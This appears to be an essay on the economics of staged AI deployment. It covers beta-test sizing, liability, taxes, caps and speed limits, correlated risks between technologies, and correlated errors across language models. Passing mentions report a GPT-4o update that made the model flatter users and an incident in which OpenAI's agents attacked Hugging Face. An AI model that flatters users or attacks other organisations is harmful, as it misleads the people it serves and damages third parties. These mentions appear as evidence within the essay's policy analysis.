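The model has one developer, a population of N people and two periods. In the first period, the developer sells a new AI algorithm to µ1 people. This beta test may produce public information about the algorithm's harms. In the second period, the developer either sells the algorithm to everyone or withdraws it.

The probability that the test produces information is

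(µ1/κ)^α,

up to a maximum of 1. The number κ is the size of the smallest test that is certain to produce information. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a low α means that even a small test will probably produce some.

A limited test makes sense only if the algorithm's expected harm is greater than its expected benefit. Otherwise the planner should release it to everyone at once. Each tester therefore causes an expected loss, which the planner accepts for the sake of the information. The ratio of information benefit to cost is

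Λ = [β/(1 − β)] × G ÷ C.

C is the expected net loss from each tester. G is the expected gain per person from being able to release the algorithm in the second period only if the information is good. The factor β/(1 − β) is the weight of the second period relative to the first. The best number of testers is then

µ1 = κ × [αΛN/κ]^(1/(1 − α)),

or κ if the formula gives a larger number.

Suppose that N is 1,000,000, κ is 100,000 and α is 0.5. For a planner with Λ = 0.02, the term in brackets is 0.1 and the exponent is 2, so the best test has 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 people. This test has a 10% chance of producing information worth ΛN, or 20,000 times the loss from one tester. Its expected benefit is therefore 2,000 times the loss from one tester, which is twice the loss from all 1,000 testers.

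A more optimistic developer with Λ = 0.1 would test on 25,000 people and have a 50% chance of getting information. By the planner's calculation, that test is worth 10,000 avoided losses but causes 25,000, so it is worse than no test. The planner would prefer no test to any test on more than 4,000 people.

If the test produces nothing, the planner withholds the algorithm, because the expected harm still exceeds the expected benefit. With 1,000 testers this happens 90% of the time, and the model has no third period in which to try again.

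The gap between the two tests depends heavily on α, as the table shows for the same population, κ and values of Λ.

| α | Planner's test | Chance of information | Developer's test | Chance of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,800 people | 45% | 13,400 people | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 people | 10% | 25,000 people | 50% |
| 0.8 | 10 people | 0.07% | 32,800 people | 41% |

When small tests reveal little, the planner almost gives up on testing, while the developer tests on more people.

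### Why the developer chooses differently

A developer's Λ is higher than the planner's for two reasons. The developer ignores most of the harm to other people, so each tester seems to add less harm and a later release seems more profitable. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are at least as optimistic as the rest of society about the amount of harm and the test results.

An unregulated developer may not run a limited test. In the model, it does so only if its own expected loss from the harm exceeds what users will pay for the algorithm. If the developer suffers as much as any one person in a population of a million, it bears about a millionth of the harm, so the expected harm has to be about a million times higher for the developer to want a test than for the planner to want one. Real developers have more reason to test, because they also risk lawsuits and damage to their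 reputations. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a voluntary test.

Harm to the users themselves can widen the gap if they overlook it, because the developer can still charge the full price. If they foresee the harm, they will pay less for the algorithm, which gives the developer a reason to be careful. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users is a plausible example of overlooked harm, since users in the small trial seemed to like the update.

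### Taxing harm after it happens

A tax on realised harm charges the developer for damage after it occurs, much as a court would. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, this tax leads the developer to run the right test and make the right decision about release.

The tax fails when the developer is too optimistic. Suppose users will pay 10 each for an algorithm. The regulator expects it to cause 15 of external harm per user, and the developer expects 5. The developer releases it, expecting to keep 5 per user after tax, while the regulator expects society to lose 5 per user. A developer that expects no external harm would release any algorithm that people would pay for.

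Limited liability creates a separate problem, even if both sides agree about the risks. Suppose an algorithm that sells for 10 has a 10% chance of causing harm of 200 per user, so the expected harm is 20. A developer that had to pay in full would expect to lose 10 per user and would withdraw the algorithm. If the developer can never pay more than its revenue, it expects to pay only 1 per user and keep 9. The expected payment would still be 1 if the harm were 2,000 per user, or 2 million. This is a serious weakness of liability for catastrophes, because once the harm is more than the developer can pay, the developer has no reason to be more careful if the harm gets worse.

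Insurance could help if insurers charged riskier developers more, and Guerreiro and colleagues mention compulsory insurance as one option. But they note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies.

A regulator may also struggle to measure the harm or trace it to one product. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, add that evidence of harm may come so late that the prospect of paying has little effect on today's decisions. They find that payments after the event, when limited in size, reduce but don't remove the conflict between developer and regulator.

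### Taxing expected harm in advance

The regulator could instead tax the developer for the harm the regulator expects, before anyone knows the outcome. The developer then can't avoid the tax by being optimistic about the damage. But its optimism still affects the size of the test, because an optimistic developer expects the results to persuade the regulator that the algorithm is safe.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example doesn't suffer from the harm but pays a tax on each tester equal to the harm the regulator expects that tester to add. If the developer expects five times as much benefit from the information as the regulator does, its Λ is still 0.1, and it still wants 25,000 testers.

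A further tax could correct this if it equaled the chance of getting information multiplied by the difference between what the developer and the regulator think the information is worth. With 1,000 testers, that comes to 0.1 × (100,000 − 20,000), or 8,000 times the loss from one tester. To set this tax, the regulator has to know what the developer believes. Asking developers won't work, because a developer could avoid the extra tax by saying it shares the regulator's fears.

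Without that knowledge, the regulator has to set one tax rate for everyone. Suppose that when developers pay a tax equal to expected harm, half have a Λ of 0.02 and half 0.1. Raising the rate shrinks both groups' tests in the same proportion, so the optimists' tests are always 25 times as large as the others'. The best single rate makes each tester cost the developer about 4.3 times as much. The optimists then test on about 1,330 people and the others on about 53. On average, these tests are worth 69% as much to society as tests on 1,000 people.

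Limited liability weakens this tax too. When expected harm exceeds revenue, the tax takes all the revenue but can't take more. A developer that is unaffected by the harm then loses nothing by adding testers, so in the example it would be willing to test on 100,000 people.

### Capping the test, then approving or withdrawing the product

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator calculate the best test size using its own beliefs and make it a legal maximum. In the example, the cap is 1,000 people. Every developer in the model wants at least that many testers, so they all test on exactly 1,000, and the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic each one is.

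After the test, the regulator updates its beliefs and approves the algorithm for everyone if the expected benefit now exceeds the expected harm. Otherwise, it orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. In the model, this two-stage policy gives the socially best result, even with limited liability, because it doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay.

In the second stage, a tax can work just as well. The regulator can charge nothing if the algorithm looks beneficial and take all the revenue if it doesn't, which amounts to approving or banning it. A complicated tax could also produce the right test in the first stage, by charging nothing for a test of exactly 1,000 people and a ruinous amount for any other size. The cap is therefore better than taxes that charge the same amount for each user, but not better than every possible tax.

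Economists have compared taxes with quantity limits since Martin Weitzman's work in the 1970s. He assumed the regulator doesn't know firms' costs and found that limits are better when the cost of producing one more unit rises slowly, because a small mistake in the tax then causes a large mistake in output. Guerreiro and colleagues also arrive at limits, but because the regulator can't see what developers believe about harm to other people.

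Guerreiro and colleagues don't claim that limits are always better. Charging for realised harm can work well if developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can make developers pay. They suggest that this view fits US reliance on liability, while the EU's bans and sandboxes are closer to their two-stage policy.

The model's "best" result is best according to the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right, the cap cuts the chance of getting information from 50% to 10%, and society will probably lose a useful product after an inconclusive test. The policy prevents developers from acting on their optimism, whether or not it is excessive.

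### If harm doesn't grow with the number of testers

The formula depends on harm being proportional to the number of users, but a single use can set off some harms. Suppose that any test, however small, has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as the losses from ten million testers. This adds an expected loss equal to that from 10,000 testers. The best test had a net benefit of only 1,000, so the planner should now forbid all tests. The optimistic developer, which put the net benefit of its own test at 25,000, would still go ahead.

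A regulator can handle this case by setting a cap of zero. Guerreiro and colleagues mention a similar result for fixed testing costs, which create a range of products that nobody should test or release.

Their formula for the chance of getting information also favors small tests, because it makes the first few testers so informative that some test is always worthwhile, however little the planner expects to gain from the information. For rare harms, it is more realistic to assume that each tester has the same small chance of revealing the answer.

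If that chance is one in 50,000, the information the planner gains from the first tester is worth only 40% of the loss that tester causes, and the information from later testers is worth less, so the planner should run no test. The optimistic developer would still test on about 35,000 people.

### If the release can't be reversed

The two-stage policy also depends on being able to withdraw the algorithm. Guerreiro and colleagues represent an irreversible release by setting β to zero, so that the second period doesn't count. Λ and the best test size are then both zero. In that case, the regulator should allow any algorithm whose expected benefit is at least as large as its expected harm, and forbid the rest.

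This is an extreme way to represent irreversibility, because information can't help even people who haven't yet used the algorithm. In a milder version, the testers can never give up the algorithm, but the regulator can still keep it from everyone else. If the two periods count equally, being unable to withdraw doubles the expected loss from each tester. The best test shrinks from 1,000 people to about 250, but is still worth running.

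A small test of an irreversible technology can still be useful if only the testers are stuck with it, but the test is useless as a safeguard if the technology can spread from them to everybody else before the regulator acts.

### When only the developer sees the evidence

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that everyone sees the test results. But a developer may learn about a danger long before the regulator does, or the regulator may not know what the developer can learn. *Robust Technology Regulation* addresses this by looking for the rule with the best worst-case result across all the ways the developer might learn.

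In this model, the developer raises the level of a technology step by step and can't lower it again. The level might be the size of an AI model or the number of people who use a financial product. Under the best rule, the developer pays a fixed fee to take part, pays nothing extra for raising the level, and has to stop at a hard limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this rule to a regulatory sandbox.

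If the regulator charges nothing extra below the limit, the developer can respond freely to what it learns. The developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would with the same information, so if bad news persuades the developer to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. A charge for each further step could make the developer stop even when continuing would be good for society.

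The hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which the developer is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same beliefs, would stop. Suppose that when a technology is used at full scale for one period, society gains 10 if it is safe and loses 90 if it is harmful, while the developer gains 10 or loses only 30. Society should stop if the probability of harm is above 10%, but the developer will continue until the probability reaches 25%, so a developer that puts it at 15% is weakly optimistic.

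A tax on each step can't reliably prevent this, because how far the developer goes also depends on what it hopes to learn next, which the regulator doesn't know. In the worst case, the developer learns nothing at first, and then each step without a disaster makes it just optimistic enough to take another. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the resulting loss to society can be unlimited. They consider this pattern natural for technologies whose harms are sudden and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic or a market crash, because people grow more confident as long as no disaster happens.

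If the regulator also learns, it should raise or lower the limit in response to its own evidence. It shouldn't move the limit just because the developer says the technology is safe, since a weakly optimistic developer would say the same. The abstract of the revised version, Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2025), describes this moving limit as the only robust rule that a regulator can carry out without committing to it in advance.

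### Speed limits when use and time both teach

Koh and Sanguanmoo's later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, combines learning by use with learning by waiting. In its model, the developer chooses a technology level each period that is at least as high as the last one, and what people know depends on both the level and the date.

People never know less as deployment expands or time passes. But ten million users for a month may reveal different things from 10,000 users for ten years, so neither can replace the other.

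The regulator sets the speed limit, a cap for the period, at the level to which it would scale the technology if it were in control and had only its own information. The developer may scale up to the cap without charge, but no further. The regulator works out a new cap in the next period.

The best cap depends on how the regulator might learn, before the second period, whether the technology is harmful. The table gives the best cap under three assumptions about this learning, using the payoffs from the weak-optimism example. Suppose the two periods have equal weight, gains and losses are proportional to scale, and the regulator puts the probability of harm at 8%.

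| What reveals the danger | First cap | Second cap if safe | Second cap if harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| One period of waiting | 0% | 100% | 0% | 9.2 |
| Use at 10% scale or more | 10% | 100% | 10% | 8.7 |

With an 8% probability of harm, full use has a positive expected value of 2 per period, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours releasing to everyone. The prospect of learning justifies a lower cap, but if only use can reveal the danger, the cap must allow enough use to reveal it. In the last row, a harmful technology stays at 10% scale because nobody can reverse the first step.

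Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in their first theorem that the speed limit has the best worst-case guarantee. This guarantee holds however the developer learns, and for a broad class of developers who, like the one in the example, take more risk than society would. The speed limit always achieves at least as much as the regulator could by running the technology itself. No rule can guarantee more, because the developer may know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

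In the example, if nothing will reveal the danger to the regulator, the cap is 100%. If the developer privately learns that the probability of harm is 30%, it expects to lose 2 per period at full scale, so it holds back. Society would have lost 20 per period, so holding back helps society much more than it helps the developer. The same is true if the developer goes slowly because it expects to learn more.

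If the developer privately puts the probability at 15%, it expects to gain 4 per period and goes ahead, although society should expect to lose 5. The speed limit doesn't prevent this. But without the developer's information, the regulator would have made the same choice, so the result is no worse than if the regulator had decided.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will still want to follow its rule later. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator can't find a new rule for the remaining periods that is never worse and sometimes better. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also gives the best guarantee for every way of learning and every type of developer in the class.

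Any rule with that guarantee must set the same cap and let the developer reach it without a penalty. The rule could also reward the developer for reaching the cap, for example by refunding a deposit. But once the project was under way, the regulator would want to cancel the refund, because it encourages the developer to continue after bad news. If the developer expected the cancellation, the promise of a refund would have no effect. A speed limit avoids this problem because it doesn't include a reward.

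This is useful because governments change and often can't bind their successors. But the guarantee covers only the worst case, so a regulator who knew how a particular developer learns might do better on average with another rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the developer's private knowledge can't make the result worse than the regulator's own choice, but that choice may be bad if the regulator has poor information.

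### What the regulator has to know

Setting a cap may take less information than setting the right tax for each developer, but it still takes a lot. To use Guerreiro and colleagues' formula, the regulator needs to know Λ, κ and α. Their theoretical paper doesn't estimate any of these for a real product.

Misjudging how many people a test needs can turn a useful test into a harmful one. Suppose the test in the example needs a million people, not 100,000, to be certain of producing information. The best test then has 100 people, and any test with more than 400 does more harm than good. A regulator that kept the cap at 1,000 would be requiring too large a test while believing it was being careful.

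The regulator in *Technology Speed Limits* needs to know what the technology is worth if safe, how much damage it does if harmful, and how the regulator's own evidence is likely to develop. It doesn't need to know how the developer learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo stress the importance of expertise in the earlier paper. In the later one, they leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how anyone would enforce them.

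Their own remarks on AI show how difficult these judgements are. In June 2026, they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm. The following month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A period without serious harm is the kind of evidence that can produce weak optimism, though the attack doesn't prove that a pause in 2023 would have been right.

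### Capture and the power to stop

A regulator can also know the right limit but fail to impose it. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that dominant firms may shape the rules to serve their own interests, which economists call regulatory capture. A firm could press for a loose cap on its own products, or for tests that its smaller rivals can't afford. The risk of capture is especially high in the second stage, because by then the developer has customers and a product to defend.

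Existing sandboxes are a poor guide to whether the two-stage policy would work, because many of them relax rules for the firms that enter. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, says they usually combine regulatory rollbacks with guidance, and finds little evidence that this is good policy. The limited evidence suggests that sandboxes help the technology firms that take part, which fits Cornelli and colleagues' findings on fundraising, but it doesn't show whether the resulting innovations benefit anyone else. Allen also objects to making innovation a goal of regulation.

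In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, by contrast, every product that is risky enough must enter the sandbox, which mainly restricts sales. A voluntary sandbox that waives rules could attract firms seeking lighter treatment and miss the developers that most need a cap. The National Taxpayers Union, an American advocacy group, recommends limiting the scope and length of such waivers to reduce the risk of "regulatory privilege".

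The EU's AI sandboxes could provide better evidence. The AI Act requires member states to set up these controlled environments, where companies can develop and test AI systems under supervision before selling them. As the deadline for setting them up approached, The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reported that critics doubted they would be effective.

The two-stage policy also requires a regulator that has the power to stop a product after the test and is willing to use it. OpenAI gave way when users objected to losing the older GPT-4o, and a regulator could face the same pressure. A cap on sales does nothing about copies that people have already downloaded, or about an AI system that causes harm inside the laboratory. Those risks require limits on what a developer may build, test or publish before the first sale.

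## When does trying several technologies help?

Society loses less by withdrawing a harmful technology if another can do the same job. This benefit is the second technology's fallback value. A trial of one technology may also provide evidence about the other. Both benefits depend on the correlation of risks, which is how much more likely one technology is to be harmful if the other is. A high correlation reduces the fallback value but makes each trial more informative about the other technology.

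### Two technologies that might be harmful

Suppose technologies A and B do the same job, and each has a 30% chance of being harmful. Let r be the correlation between their risks. If r is 0, the risks are independent, and if r is 1, either both technologies are harmful or neither is. The probability that both are harmful is

0.3 × 0.3 + r × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.09 + 0.21r.

The other probabilities follow from this one.

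| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are harmful | 9% | 19.5% | 30% |
| At least one is safe | 91% | 80.5% | 70% |
| At least one is harmful | 51% | 40.5% | 30% |
| B is harmful, if A proves harmful | 30% | 65% | 100% |
| B is harmful, if A proves safe | 30% | 15% | 0% |

If r is 1, B is no use as a fallback, because it is harmful whenever A is. Trying B after A would also produce no new evidence, because the trial of A would already have shown whether B is harmful.

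Suppose a safe technology is worth 100 to society, and a harmless trial can show for certain whether a technology is safe. Having only technology A is worth 70 on average. Having both A and B is worth 91 if their risks are independent, 80.5 if the correlation between their risks, r, is 0.5, and 70 if r is 1. Having B as a fallback therefore adds 21, 10.5 or 0.

A fallback technology is worth less when trying it can cause damage. Suppose that a harmful technology causes a loss of 100 before it is withdrawn, and that society can recover from the loss. If A proves harmful and the risks are independent, trying B is worth 70 − 30 = 40 on average. If the correlation r is 0.5, B still has a 35% chance of being safe, but trying it is worth 35 − 65 = −30, so society should stop after A. Trying B is worthwhile only if r is below about 0.29.

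*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) mentions two successful switches between technologies. Governments decided that the harms of chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants and leaded petrol outweighed their benefits, and moved industry to hydrofluorocarbons and unleaded petrol. The replacements cost more at the time, but regulation encouraged the research that made them practical. The switch from petrol to electric cars has been much slower. Both were on the road at the start of the twentieth century, and people have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, but drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers.

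### Learning about a dangerous technology from a milder one

High correlation is useful when one of the technologies is much safer to test. Suppose a mild technology causes a loss of 10 if it is harmful. A powerful one causes a loss of 1,000 if it is harmful and brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe. Each again has a 30% chance of being harmful. Releasing the powerful technology without a test has an expected value of 70 − 300 = −230, so society should hold it back.

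Suppose society tries the mild technology first and finds it safe. The chance that the powerful one is harmful then falls to 30% × (1 − r). Releasing it makes sense if that chance is below about 9%, which requires r to be above 0.70. With perfect correlation, testing the mild technology before deciding on the powerful one is worth 67, even if the mild technology brings no benefit of its own. The test gives no information about the powerful technology if the risks are independent.

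*Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) applies this reasoning to different uses of one technology. It suggests keeping AI out of nuclear plants until its use in industries with less obvious dangers has shown that people can control it. The suggestion is based on Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which a disaster strikes every sector at once, so the sectors' risks are perfectly correlated. But in that model people learn about the risk as time passes, so the nuclear example also has to assume that they learn from using the technology.

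Variety can also reduce the evidence about each design. If users divide three million harmless uses equally between two designs with unrelated faults, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 500,000 on each design's risk per use. If they all used a single design, the bound would be one in a million. Evidence accumulates faster with a single design, but all users are exposed to the same fault.

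### When the first harm is permanent

A fallback helps only if society can still switch to it. If the harm is a catastrophe, releasing A and B together raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from 30% to 51% when their risks are independent. With five independent technologies, the chance is 83%. If the risks are perfectly correlated, the chance stays at 30% however many technologies society releases, because either all of them are harmful or all are safe.

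So independence makes a fallback valuable, but it also makes trying everything at once dangerous. Trying the technologies in turn avoids part of this problem. If society tries B only after A has proved harmful, the chance of at least one harmful release stays at 30%. But society then gets B only after A has caused harm, so B is useless if that harm is permanent.

Many dangerous technologies would fall in between, since their early failures would probably be survivable but might not be. Suppose one harmful technology in ten causes a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, while the other nine cause minor harm that leads to their withdrawal. A harmful technology then has an expected loss of about 100, as in the earlier example. Society should try A and, if A causes only minor harm, should also try B as long as r is below about 0.29. If the catastrophe's loss were 10,000, society shouldn't try either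 technology.

Trying several technologies helps when harm usually first appears on a survivable scale and the second technology is unlikely to share the first one's fault. A small initial release can help keep early harm survivable, but it doesn't make the two technologies different.

### Improving the harmful technology instead

Researchers can improve a harmful technology until its benefits outweigh its harms, instead of switching to another. In a 2025 *Journal of Public Economics* paper on the direction of innovation, Gans examines when they should do so.

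The model has two technologies, A and B, and two periods. Each sector of the economy is better suited to one technology or the other. A fixed number of scientists divide their effort between them, and the more effort a technology gets, the more likely it is to advance by one step in quality. Each step adds Δ to the technology's benefit. A harmful technology also does damage d, which is more than the benefit of one step but less than the benefit of two. Society should therefore abandon a harmful technology that has advanced once, but use one that has advanced twice. As in Gans's single-technology model, people discover harm only through use.

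Suppose only A advances in the first period, every sector uses it, and it proves harmful. B is still untried and has a probability µ of being harmful. If only A advances in the second period, its net benefit is 2Δ − d. If only B advances, its expected net benefit is Δ − µd. A planner should give more than half of the research effort to A when the first amount is larger, which means

µ > (d − Δ) ÷ d.

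(Both amounts are for the sector best suited to the technology. Averaging over all sectors halves them, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

Suppose Δ is 100 and µ is 30%. If d is 125, another advance in A is worth 75 and a first advance in B is worth 62.5, so the planner should favour A, even though it has already caused harm. Gans calls this doubling down. If d is 160, another advance in A is worth 40 and a first advance in B is worth 52, so the planner should favour B.

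Putting more research into A can make sense even after it proves harmful, because A has a head start and B may be just as harmful. Even when both technologies have advanced and only one has proved harmful, the planner should keep some scientists working on the harmful one, because the sectors best suited to it would gain a lot from a better version.

Gans assumes that the two risks are independent, so harm from A doesn't change the chance that B is harmful. Positive correlation strengthens the case for doubling down. In the example with d at 160, if the correlation is r, harm from A raises the chance that B is harmful from 30% to 0.3 + 0.7r. The planner should favour A once r is above about 0.11. If r is above 0.46, B wouldn't be worth using even if it advanced, so all the scientists should work on A.

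This argument assumes that the damage, d, is less than 2Δ, which rules out catastrophes. Gans notes that if the damage is larger, society should never use a technology it knows to be harmful, and the case for banning it is stronger. With d at 250 and independent risks, all the research should go to B, which has an expected net benefit of 100 − 75 = 25. But if the risks have a correlation of just 0.15, B isn't worth using either. For large harms, a second technology is a useful fallback only if its risks are nearly unrelated to those of the first.

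The argument also fails if the damage grows in proportion to the technology's quality, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. A harmful technology is then worth using either at every quality or at none, so improving it can't make it worth using.

In his earlier draft on AI adoption, Gans put more weight on variety. He pointed out that discovering a harm helps little if regulators have no workable alternative to offer, and that by then the leading technology may be too far ahead to replace. He recommended funding basic research on neglected designs even while one design dominates the market. The two papers are compatible, because a planner who expects to commit further to a technology after some harms still needs an alternative in case of worse ones.

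Left alone, the market tends to concentrate on the leading technology. Firms and scientists ignore the harm to others. Scientists also compare their own expected share of the rewards from each technology, and ignore how much moving to the more crowded one reduces the other's chance of success. This second mistake occurs even if both technologies are harmless.

### Liability, taxes and bans

Gans also compares ways a regulator could respond once A has proved harmful. A ban on research into A is the worst, because it leaves the harmful version in use. A ban on using A is better, but nobody then has a reason to improve it. A tax equal to the damage is at least as good as a ban on use, because an improved version of A could still be worth using after the tax.

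Making firms liable for harm after it happens is at least as good as the tax. In this comparison, the regulator can tax a technology only after it has proved harmful, so firms using B ignore the risk that B is harmful too. Liability makes them consider that risk, because they expect to pay if harm occurs. Bryan and Teodoridis reach a similar conclusion about AI, and would reserve advance restrictions for specific harms that developers can foresee and prevent.

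Liability's advantage comes partly from uncertainty about B. If both technologies have proved harmful, the tax and liability lead to the same result in the model. They should also lead to the same result under perfect correlation, provided the regulator treats harm from A as proof that B is harmful too and taxes both.

The ranking doesn't hold for catastrophes because firms' liability is limited. In the model, damage is at most twice the benefit of one step, so firms can always pay for at least half of it. They couldn't do that after a catastrophe. Paying afterward also can't restore the chance to switch to B if the catastrophe has destroyed that chance.

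### When one failure is good news for the other

Risks can also be negatively correlated, so that bad news about one technology is good news about another. Klein and Rady (2011) study this case in *Negatively Correlated Bandits*. Economists use "bandit", a nickname for a slot machine, to mean a choice between a safe option and one with unknown odds.

Two players each choose between a safe project with a known return and a risky project that may be good or bad. A good project produces successes at random times, and a bad one never does. Exactly one of the two risky projects is good, and both players see all the results. For example, one drug company may believe that a virus causes a disease while another believes that a bacterium does. If the first company searches for a year without success, a bacterium becomes more likely to be the cause.

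Suppose the players discount the future at 5% a year, a good project succeeds about once every five years, and its average return is 1.5 times the safe return. A player working alone would give up once the chance of having the good project fell below 29%. The two players' chances add to 100%, so they can't both be below 29%, and at least one player keeps trying until they learn which project is good. If a good project returned only 1.1 times the safe return, the cut-off would be 67%. Starting from even odds, neither player would try, and society would never learn which project was good.

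When the two projects are perfectly positively correlated, each failure discourages both players, and each would rather let the other experiment. They stop too early, so society is more likely than it should be to never learn the truth. Klein and Rady also consider imperfect negative correlation, where both projects may be bad, for example because a genetic defect causes the disease. The search may then end without an answer, but in the equilibria they construct, this is no more likely than under a planner.

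In their model, a player whose project fails loses only the safe return they gave up, so the case for trying both doesn't extend to dangerous technologies. In the example with two 30% risks, the correlation r can't fall below about −0.43. At that value A and B are never both harmful, so if A proves harmful, B is certain to be a safe fallback. But releasing both at once would have a 60% chance of causing harm. Pairs like this are probably uncommon, since technologies that do the same job often share materials, methods and users.

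### How nuclear power lost its alternatives

In the 1950s, researchers were working on dozens of types of nuclear reactor, which differed widely in safety and efficiency. A few decades later, most of the world's nuclear power came from light-water reactors, which use ordinary water. Heavy-water reactors, which use water made with a heavier form of hydrogen, initially had lower running costs and were probably safer, according to Gans's account of a 1990 study by the economic historian Robin Cowan. But the US Navy chose light water for its submarines, and private companies built on that work when they designed civilian power stations. Canada was the exception, and still uses heavy water.

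Regulation then narrowed the choice further. Bryan and Teodoridis report that by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and that its safety rules suited existing designs. They argue that even then light water wasn't considered the most promising design for safety or efficiency, and that the rules held back alternatives such as molten-salt reactors, which engineers are only now returning to.

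A regulator that approves only proven designs has a sensible reason for each decision, because a design with a long record is easier to assess. But an untried design can't build a record without approval, so together these decisions leave the industry with no alternative design to fall back on. They also make risks more correlated across the industry, since a basic fault in the common design would affect most plants.

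According to Gans, safety concerns halted new nuclear construction in general after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A fallback therefore needs public acceptance as well as different engineering. Heavy-water reactors may have been little use as a fallback by then if people saw the accident as evidence against all nuclear power. The history doesn't prove that another design would have done better, because nobody ran the alternatives on the same scale for as long.

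### How often do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Several companies now sell AI models that do similar jobs, so some might serve as fallbacks for others. Nobody has measured how correlated their catastrophic risks are, but researchers have measured how often the models make the same ordinary errors.

The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, which avoids counting models as similar just because both are usually right.

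| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm, after allowing for other features such as accuracy. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

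Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of that agreement among the models is reasonable, since a few applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected couldn't rely on the next employer's model to correct the mistake.

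Correlations between pairs of technologies don't determine how likely it is that all the available technologies will be harmful. If three technologies each have a 30% chance of being harmful and no two are correlated, the chance that all three are harmful can be anything from 0% to 9%. It is 2.7% if the risks are fully independent.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models from mid-2026, on 330 maths problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%, depending on the method. The 5.2% figure is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. But the result is a good reason not to calculate the safety of a group of technologies from pairs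 alone.

Predictions show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, and the questions may have differed in difficulty. Part of the correlation comes from the questions themselves, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

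Choosing models from different companies gives only weak protection against shared errors. In a smaller set of 15 models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different ones. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that models from different companies share errors partly because the companies train on overlapping public data, build on the same earlier models and use the same tests.

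Two models giving the same wrong answer to a maths problem is weak evidence that they share a dangerous behaviour. But overlapping training data and common base models could cause both shared errors and shared dangerous behaviours. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in one model should therefore consider rival models more likely to have it, and test them for it before treating any of them as a fallback.

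Variety still brings some benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an experiment in which three AI-written versions of a program voted on each result, cutting the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it describes, combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

Society also has to be able to tell which technology is safe. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. This was because the models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Similarly, a safe technology may be available when the leading one fails, but if most of the others share its fault, their agreement doesn't show which one is safe.

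## What does a race between developers do to staged deployment?

The alternatives to a dangerous technology often belong to rival companies, and each decides for itself when to release. If whoever deploys first wins most of the market, a developer has a reason to skip stages. If the rivals' products are likely to share a fault, it also has a reason to wait for another company to discover it.

### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

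In what economists call strategic experimentation, people learn from one another's trials as well as their own. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, cite Bolton and Harris (1999) and Keller and colleagues (2005) for games of this kind, in which each player chooses at every moment how intensively to experiment. Players usually experiment too little, for much the same reason that adopters in Frick and Ishii's model start too late.

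Suppose two developers plan to release products with the same possible fault. A beta test would cost the developer that runs it 6, and the public result would be worth 10 to each of them. Society gains from a test, since the result is worth 20 in total. But each developer would rather the other ran it, because it would then gain 10 instead of 4. If they behave alike and can't coordinate, each will test with a probability of 40%, because not testing is then also worth 4 on average. This leaves a 36% chance that neither tests. With five developers, the chance that nobody tests rises to 53%, although the result is now worth 50 in total. If the test cost 12, no developer would run it.

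Developers of dangerous products mostly wait for bad news about a rival's release. If none of them releases anything, they learn nothing from the absence of bad news.

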